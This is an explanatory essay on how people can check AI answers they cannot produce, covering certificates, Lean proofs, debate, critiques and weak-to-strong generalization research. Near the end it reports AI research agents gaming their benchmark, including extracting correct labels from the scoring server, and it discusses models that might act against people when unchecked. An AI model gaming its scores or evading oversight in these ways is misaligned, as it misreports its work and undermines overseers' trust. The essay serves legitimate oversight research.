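Even a few shared mistakes could matter, though. If the trained raters and the online raters both misjudged a sentence that the AI got right, the study would count the online raters as correct and the AI as wrong. Correcting that label would take one point from the online raters and give one to the AI. The online raters led by only about 30 points on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so 15 such mistakes, about 5% of the labels, would have erased their lead.

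Routing needs labels for only a sample of sentences, so it isn't circular. A company could pay experts to label 2,000 sentences, use those labels to set a threshold, and apply it to millions of others. This works as long as the new sentences resemble the labelled ones and neither the AI nor the raters have changed much. Raters can change quickly, as they did in the third wave of the fact-checking study.

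Jain and colleagues expect labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and labels for the hardest questions are already very expensive. If an AI is right on about half of its low-confidence answers, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 100 labelled problems. At three days of a specialist's time per geometry problem, it would take 300 days of work to check a single model's confidence score on its low-confidence answers alone.

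## Checking an answer one could not have produced

Labels for hard problems would take much less work to produce if people could check an answer without first solving the problem. The possibility of such checks is also the best reply to the claim that an overseer who cannot evaluate a task has no evidence about whether any single answer is right. Someone who would need an hour to solve a large maze may need only a minute to check a route someone else has drawn.

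Fok and Weld use this difference to argue that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the answer. In their main example, an AI judges whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only yes or no, a person must trust it blindly, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If it also highlights a route, she can check whether the route runs into a wall. She can then accept the sound routes and spend her time on the mazes where the AI's route fails. Together, she and the AI can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

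### What a certificate proves

Fok and Weld compare the highlighted route to what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that makes an answer quick to check. Certificates are especially useful for NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose "yes" answers have such evidence. One such problem is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A network with 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings, and nobody knows a method that avoids an enormous search in the worst cases. But if the network has 300 connections, checking a proposed colouring takes only 300 comparisons.

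The maze check can prove only that there is a way through, which it does when the highlighted route is valid. If the route crosses a wall, another route may still work, and if the AI answers "no", it has no route to highlight.

Even after a check fails, the AI's answer can be more likely right than wrong. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time when it says "yes", a maze has a way through, and 2% of its correct answers come with a faulty route. Out of 10,000 "yes" answers, 9,900 are right, and 198 of these have a faulty route. The other 100 are wrong, and all of them have a faulty route because no valid one exists. Someone who rejected the answer whenever she found a fault would therefore be wrong in 198 of 298 cases, or about two-thirds of the time. Fok and Weld describe correct answers with faulty explanations as right for the wrong reason, and add that a person who avoids the mistake of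 rejecting them still has to solve the problem from scratch. In mathematics, too, a gap in a proof does not make the theorem false.

A small change to the question can make the same kind of explanation insufficient for checking the answer. If a maze has three exits and the AI must pick the one closest to the start, drawing a path to its choice shows that the exit can be reached, but the person would still have to measure the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not lead to complementarity, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

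Suppose a person asks an AI for the nearest exit from a maze, and it draws paths of 30, 35 and 50 steps to three exits. The person can confirm that each path is valid, but not that it is the shortest route to its exit. The exit at 35 steps may have a 25-step route that the AI missed, which would make it closer than the exit at 30. To allow a full check, the AI could write on every square its distance from the start. If the start is numbered 0 and neighbouring squares with no wall between them never differ by more than 1, no exit can be closer than its number. But the person would have to look at every square, which takes about as long as solving the maze by working outwards from the start.

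An incomplete check may still save enough work to be worthwhile. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a route would help almost as much as highlighting all of it. They also show that the same style of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader doesn't need to check further. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the highlight does little to confirm the answer, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

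An explanation can help a user check an answer even if it does not reflect how the AI reached that answer. A valid route through a maze is still valid if the AI found it by luck. Research on explainable AI has mostly tried to reveal the process behind an answer. This can help engineers find faults in a model, but it rarely lets a user check a particular decision.

### Which explanations helped

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the pair achieved complementarity:

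| Explanation allowed verification | No complementarity | Complementarity, perhaps not due to the explanation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Most of the 21 failures involved explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI, on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or spotting fake hotel reviews. In the three unclear cases, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The five successes came from trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

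The pattern may be less clear than it looks. Fok and Weld made the classification themselves, after the results had appeared, and in two of the five successes the "explanation" was an interactive exchange with an AI, which is not a certificate in the way a route is. The type of task could explain the pattern as well as the type of explanation could, because the successes all involve questions with a definite answer, while many of the failures involve predicting what people will do. Still, the theory offers a plausible reason why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference on average, since few of the explanations researchers had tested gave people anything to check.

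Psychologists noticed something similar in groups of people long before AI advice. On some problems, a group needs only one member with the right answer, because that member can convince the rest. According to Fok and Weld, Laughlin and Adamopoulos set out four conditions in 1980 for an answer to be demonstrable in this way:

- The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics in which to state the problem.
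- The system contains enough information for a solution.
- Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognize a correct solution when they see it.
- The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The geometry problem comes close to meeting these conditions. Mathematicians share a language and rules of proof, the statement of the problem determines the answer, and an AI can write out as many steps as anyone wants. But the mathematician from another branch does not know enough to recognize a correct solution.

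### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can recognize a correct answer for her. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and around 42% of the main results came with a formal, computer-checkable proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

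A formal proof is a certificate that a computer can check. Its author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and the program Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, no matter how obscure the argument is or who or what produced it.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem as written is the one that people had in mind. OpenAI ran into this problem with an early system, described in *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022). A reader in a Lean community discussion noticed a typo in one of the formal problems. A line that should have defined a second function, g, defined f again, which made the problem much easier. The proof was valid, but only for the problem with the typo. Student contractors had written the formal statements, and the person who replied to the reader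 acknowledged that such mistakes had happened before.

If the assumptions in a formal statement contradict each other, the proof checker Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. For example, any claim about a number that is both even and odd can be proved, because no such number exists. A person therefore has to read the statement and any new definitions it uses.

This is usually much less work than reading the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published ten earlier results in August 2026 in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and compare the ten theorems with the problems they are supposed to solve. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it helped formalize the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. The mathematician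 with the geometry problem might still need help with the definitions in the statement, but she could ask a specialist to read half a page rather than spend several days on a solution.

A formal proof also does not establish whether a result is new or important. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Missing citations affect who deserves credit for a theorem but not whether it is true.

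For the results without a Lean proof, someone has to read the argument. When OpenAI tried ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

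It is unclear who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Either way, people found the error after publication, whereas Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the wrong sign.

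According to Infobae, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean. Finding the errors will be slow. If each of the 372 families of results has one main result, about 216 main results have no formal proof, and reading them at one month of expert time each would take 18 years of work. Infobae also reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, with just one formally verified. Another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

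### When checking does not pay

Even a check that never fails may cost more than it is worth. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer eventually costs a company 100 hours of work, and that a specialist needs 24 hours to replace it with a correct one. Catching an error then saves 76 hours. If the AI is right 90% of the time, only one check in ten catches anything, so checking every answer pays only if it takes less than 7.6 hours. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to about 46 minutes. In general, checking pays when

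c < (1 − a)(L − s)

where c is the cost of a check, a is the AI's accuracy, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and s is the cost of solving the problem properly. A better AI therefore makes checking harder to justify unless checks become cheaper too or errors become more costly. Lean helps because a computer does most of the checking, although someone still has to produce the formal proof.

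Most checks also let some errors through, and these errors are the plausible ones. Suppose an AI offers proofs for 1,000 hard problems, of which 100 are sound and 900 are flawed. Even a very good reviewer, who passes every sound proof and only 2% of the flawed ones, will approve 18 flawed proofs, so about 15% of the proofs she approves will be wrong. On harder problems, a smaller share of the AI's proofs will tend to be sound, so a larger share of those that look right to her will be wrong.

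On some tasks, no explanation can prove that the AI's answer is correct. Whether a borrower will repay a loan, for example, depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Fok and Weld suggest that on such tasks an explanation can at best expose a fatal flaw. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But they think such revealing mistakes are rare, since the explanation for a bad decision is often credible.

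### AI help with checking

AI can also help people check answers that do not come with a certificate. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges between them. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument may still recognize it once the other side points it out.

Early results on reading comprehension were mixed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues found that reading one round of arguments for and against an answer did not make people more accurate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an unreliable AI assistant in a chat did better than the AI alone and better than they did unaided. In Fok and Weld's view, the chat allowed verification,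 while the single round of arguments did not.

In later experiments, the debaters had read a long story that was hidden from the judge, but they could show the judge short quotations from it. The debaters were people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024).

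| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74%, with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 60%, with no arguments |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI | 76% | 48%, with no arguments |

Much of the help the judges got probably came from the quotations. These are a partial certificate, since the judge can rely on the words being in the story, but a debater may leave out a sentence that changes their meaning. The debates also gave judges facts they could not have had otherwise. The mathematician's position is different, because she has already read the whole problem but lacks skill.

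Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested both situations with weaker AI systems as judges. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to a random side. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge had not seen the text. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge had all the information, including mathematics and programming. In Jain and colleagues' study, fact-checkers could search the web themselves, and a one-round debate did not significantly help them either.

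Comparing debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time also favors debate. A judge who picks the right side in 84% of debates would do worse than someone who accepted every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time. So debate is most useful when people have reason to suspect the AI's answers, for example because it may be trying to deceive them, or when the debates produce training labels and nobody has a better source for them.

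Critiques can also help people check answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false bugs.

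A route through a maze can show that an answer is right, whereas a critique can only show that one is wrong. A programmer can often confirm an alleged bug by running the code on one input, and a confirmed bug shows that the code is wrong. If the critic finds nothing, the code may be correct or the critic may have missed something. Likewise, ten critiques that find no error in the answer to the geometry problem would not prove it right.

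Results from 2025 are encouraging for people as judges, but less so for oversight of much stronger systems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three, which included finding a hidden backdoor in code. In chess, a gap that size would give the stronger player about 91% of the points. These figures depend on how the games were set up, but they suggest that checking gets harder as the gap widens, even when the overseer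 has help.

### Signs that people trust

People can often check a trivia answer they could not recall, because the clues in the question can confirm it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. For part of each game, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then settled on a final answer together.

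| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AI systems on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is complementarity with an AI that was clearly stronger than the people. One question asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that nitrogen, element 7, is right. The team kept its first answer, nitrogen.

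The result may make the teams look somewhat better than they are. The question writers deliberately chose questions on which people and AI had different strengths. The study also had no control group that reconsidered its answers without seeing the AI's, so some of the improvement may come from a second round of discussion. In 5.5% of cases, the final answer was correct even though neither the team nor either AI had it at first.

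To find out what made teams trust an answer, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The best predictors of a team's choice tended to be surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%), its semantic similarity (66%) and its word overlap (63%). Only grounding in evidence was among the top six predictors for both. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question also made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

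So people paid attention to the explanations, but partly to the wrong things. However, a language model rated understanding and coherence, which weakens the comparison. If the model recognized the right answer, it may have rated the explanation for that answer more highly, and players who did not know the answer could not have judged the explanations that way. The findings are also correlations from a small group of players, so they do not prove that adding quotations to an explanation would make people trust it more. If it would, developers could win people's trust without making the answers more accurate.

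Agreement misled the teams more clearly. When a team's first answer was wrong, one of its two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, and the other gave a correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The confidence scores did little to settle disagreements because the systems used them differently. Gor and colleagues had an experienced trivia player watch recordings of the games and note the reason for each revision. Teams that went by the confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, while teams that drew on their own subject knowledge were right 92.4% of the time. The mathematician lacks that knowledge for the geometry problem, so without a formal proof she would have to go by the less reliable signs.

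## Weak-to-strong generalization: training a model on labels worse than its own answers

Proofs, debates and critiques are meant to help a person judge an answer better. In another line of research, developers accept that many of her judgements will be wrong. They train a model on those judgements anyway and test whether it is more reliable than its training labels. When it is, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

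Suppose the mathematician marks 1,000 geometry proofs as sound or flawed, and 700 of her marks are right, though she can't say which 700. Developers then fine-tune a strong model on her marks, which means they train it further on these examples until it can mark proofs itself. If the model copies her exactly, it will be right 70% of the time, but it could be right more often than she is if it learns what she was trying to do. The question is now whether a model can learn to do better than her flawed judgements, rather than when she should accept an answer.

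She can then learn very little about the model's accuracy from how often it agrees with her. A perfect model would agree with her on only 70% of the proofs, because it would contradict her wherever she was wrong. A model that is right only 40% of the time could also agree with her on 70%, if all the disagreements fell on proofs she had marked correctly. And a model that agreed with her every time would repeat all her mistakes.

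*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that introduced the idea, argues that a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only need to show it which task people want done. This would explain how a model can do better than its training labels. A 2025 blog post with the same title compares the model to a student who learns correctly from a textbook full of typos.

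Whether the model learns to repeat the labels' mistakes depends largely on whether those mistakes follow a pattern. If the mathematician's 300 wrong marks are scattered at random, the model cannot predict them, so its best guess for any proof is the right mark. But if she always passes proofs that cite a famous theorem, the model can predict those mistakes, and training will push it to repeat them.

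### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human overseer, which made the experiments fast and easy to score. For each task they trained three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels a new set of examples, making many mistakes.
- The strong student is a large model trained on the weak supervisor's labels.
- The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels, which gives an estimate of the best it can do.

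They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak)/(ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

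The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into yes-or-no questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
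| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply people prefer) | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies, without the preference labels |

The reward modelling result is the most worrying, because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

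In chess, PGR was lower for larger student models, so the researchers tried using a chain of models. The smallest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which labelled examples for the next, and so on. This helped considerably in chess, but only a little in early tests on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

The largest improvement on language tasks came from what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. In plain fine-tuning, training pulls the student towards the supervisor's label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula in which the target is

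(1 − α) × w + α × s

where w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, s is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%, which rounds to 0. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 70% and so towards changing its answer to yes. The mixture is 35%, so the student can go on answering no.

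With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. That makes sense, because the method reinforces the student's own answers whether they are right or wrong, and a smaller student's answers are less likely to be better than the labels.

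### When the student copies its supervisor

After plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors, in many cases more often than the supervisors were right, which means they shared some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, at least 15 of those shared answers are wrong. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly by making students copy fewer mistakes. In a handful of cases, the student was right more often than it agreed with its supervisor.

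Copying also got worse as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before the student had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. But Burns and colleagues could find the peak only by looking at the correct labels, which they describe as cheating. EleutherAI, a research group, writes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at predicting its supervisor's labels.

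More encouragingly, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human overseers may get worse results than these. First, people's mistakes may be easier to imitate than small models' mistakes. Nobody had trained the large models to predict what small models say, but future models will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say. A model trained on the mathematician's marks might learn to predict her marks more easily than it learns to judge the proofs.

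The other is that the large models' pretraining data came from people who could already do many of these tasks. It probably included simple science questions much like those in one of the benchmarks. No such text exists for a problem that no human has solved. Burns and colleagues tested this concern with images, using AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student did much better than AlexNet, so the effect does not require the student to have seen labelled answers during pretraining. But people can easily classify the pictures, so the test does not show that a model can go beyond what people know.

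The 2025 blog post is more pessimistic. Its author expects the effect to disappear as the gap between supervisor and student grows, because a strong enough student will eventually learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. The post also argues that if the method works by bringing out behaviour already present in the pretraining data, its limit should be roughly the best human performance in that data, though it accepts that neural networks might generalize somewhat further for other reasons. So far, larger students have been found to copy fewer mistakes, which counts against the first prediction. But those students had not read large amounts of text by their supervisors, as a model supervised by people would have.

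### How much a student can gain

Mathematical work has made the role of disagreement more precise. Suppose the truth is a straight line, the student can learn only straight lines, and the supervisor's labels wobble around the true line. The student cannot reproduce the wobbles, so it ends up closer to the truth than the labels are. Researchers call the distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels the misfit. Earlier work had related the student's gain over its supervisor to this misfit for numerical predictions scored by squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification.

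Their main result assumes that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any mixture of them, which is often untrue of neural networks. They also prove a version for mixtures of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

A more accurate supervisor does not always produce a better student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn linearly, inheriting the supervisor's errors that they can represent and filtering out the rest. They construct two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. In the first, the student's error is 3 because it cannot represent the supervisors' largest errors. In the second, the student can represent those errors, and its own error is 6. So if the mathematician makes many mistakes that a model has trouble imitating, she may be a better source of labels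 than a colleague who makes fewer mistakes that are easy to imitate.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove limits for classification. Let D be the average disagreement between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. Then

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C√D

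where C is a constant. The student can improve a lot on its supervisor only if it disagrees with it a lot, yet ordinary training tries to make D as small as possible. If training succeeded completely, D would be zero and the student would be no better than its supervisor.

They prove a similar limit for calibration. On yes-or-no questions, the average calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most √(1 − e^(−D)), which is about 10 percentage points if D is 0.01. A supervisor whose confidence is off by 25 points on average would then produce a student whose confidence is off by at least 15. This matters for confidence-based routing, because a student that is more accurate than its supervisor may still be badly overconfident.

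### Using only some of the labels

Developers can also leave out labels that are probably wrong. Lang and colleagues train the strong model to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. Where it probably does, they use its own answer as the training label. Elsewhere they use the weak supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. In one experiment, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervised a model with 14 billion parameters:

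| PGR | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 21% | 27% | 35% |

The student trained on selective labels did best on all three benchmarks, but it closed only about a seventh of the gap on BoolQ. The confidence loss, which had done very well in 2023, made the student worse than GPT-2 on BoolQ. With a larger supervisor, the confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on BoolQ.

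In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct, and keep only the labels it rates most likely to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, students trained on these labels did significantly better than students trained on correct labels in one of eight comparisons, about as well in five, and worse in two.

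These results nearly close the whole gap, but they also reveal a weakness of PGR. In one comparison, the supervisor was right 43.1% of the time and the large student 73.8% before any training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student to 74.7%, on filtered labels to 80.9%, and on correct labels to 81.2%. These figures give the student trained on randomly chosen labels a PGR of 0.83, but the untrained student would already have scored 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's accuracy. By that measure, randomly chosen labels recovered 12% of the possible gain and filtered labels 96%.

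The correctness of the labels sometimes mattered little. In an experiment on competition mathematics, the supervisor solved only about 4% of the test problems. Training on its unfiltered labels raised a student's accuracy from 10.9% to 19.6%, while filtered labels raised it to 22.0% and correct labels to 22.9%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from practising the task, even with wrong labels.

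Both selective methods need some correct labels. Lang and colleagues use other question sets with answer keys to train their model to judge its own knowledge, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues train their filter the same way. The filter worked on new questions in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Unfamiliar examples

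Weak-to-strong training can fail when the supervisor labels examples unlike those it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. The mathematician could face the same problem, since she learned to judge proofs in her own branch and would be labelling proofs in another.

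Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, a method that uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all of them agree. It then trains on all the examples while the method adjusts how much weight each supervisor gets. The most accurate supervisor usually received the most weight, although the student never saw which labels were correct. RAVEN clearly outperformed the alternatives on unfamiliar data.

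This works when supervisors make different mistakes. Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors reveal only how their errors differ, not an error they all share. If ten mathematicians all overlook the same kind of gap in a geometry proof, comparing their marks won't reveal it.

### AI agents working on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the tools to run experiments, share findings and submit predictions for scoring. The supervisor and student were small open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. These two models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, a task much like the reward modelling on which the 2023 methods had done badly.

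Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they could invent new methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines this with the strong model's prediction. In a simplified example, suppose the strong model assigns an 80% probability to people having preferred reply A, but the weak supervisor chose B, and the supervisor is right 65% of the time on similar examples. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A are 0.8 × 0.35 to 0.2 × 0.65, which gives A a probability of about 68%. The student trains on that probability instead of the label B. The method then uses the trained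 student to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and repeats the process.

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

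Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. They suspect that they got too little information out of the strong model because they asked it only for a one-word choice between the two replies. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, the study does not show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would do in production.

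The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and chose that answer.
- On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.
- Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next one.
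- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed their prediction for a single test example and checked whether the PGR went up or down.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. Even without deliberate tricks, a method scored hundreds of times on the same test will partly fit that test, so the results on new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. But new test data does not always expose shortcuts, since Wen and colleagues found that some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder problems they had set aside to test generalization.

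### Success without an answer key

Calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. In these experiments the researchers had those labels and only the weak supervisor lacked them, but nobody can calculate PGR when the correct answers are unknown. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and say they checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

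Li and Cai prove that, without an answer key, a developer can't in general tell whether the training has helped. They describe two worlds in which the examples, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are all identical, and only the truth differs. Training on one supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in the first world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the second. Everything the developer can observe is the same in both, so no method can reliably determine whether she should use the student or keep the supervisor.

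Their proof covers squared error and linear learning rather than the fine-tuning of whole language models, but a more complicated model seems unlikely to make the missing truth easier to infer. They also show that a sample of correct labels can settle the question. The number of labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their labels differ, not on the size of the student. Such a sample would be expensive but possible to get for the geometry proofs, and impossible to get for tasks that nobody can grade.

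The experimental results would carry over to those tasks only if three conditions held. The student would already need the relevant knowledge, even though no human text contains it. People's mistakes would have to be about as hard to imitate as a small model's. And the methods that work where researchers can measure accuracy would have to work where they cannot. The evidence on this last condition is not very reassuring, since the confidence loss failed on BoolQ with a weak supervisor and one of the agents' two best methods failed on code.

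Researchers could test the second condition more directly by using real people as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models on questions whose answers the researchers know. The children would make human mistakes, though these might differ from the mistakes a mathematician makes outside her field.

Proponents accept much of this criticism. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post by one of the 2023 study's co-authors, says that using the method on tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith on generalization". Its author does not want to take that leap, partly because a very capable model would probably know when people could not check it and might act against them then. A student could therefore do well on every task people can grade and still give bad answers on the others.

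The post replies that the method can be useful without the leap. For example, people could judge debates between AI systems, and a strong model could learn from their judgements and apply them to new debates. Those judgements would be better labels than people could give unaided, so the strong model would have less to correct. Its goal is also limited to aligning models somewhat beyond human level, which could then do the research needed to align stronger ones. Anthropic likewise hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train AI agents to evaluate research that is hard to score.

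Another way to check a model without knowing the answers is to test its consistency. Burns and colleagues suggest that a good student's answers should be logically consistent and should stay the same when the question is rephrased. The blog post proposes using many such checks at once, so that a dishonest model could pass them all only if its lies were extremely consistent. The 2026 agents provide some support. One of their methods rewarded the student for being confident and for keeping the same preference when the two replies swapped places, and it reached a PGR of 0.93. But a model that always preferred the longer reply would also pass that swap check perfectly. The researchers knew from the answer key that the student had learned something better than that.

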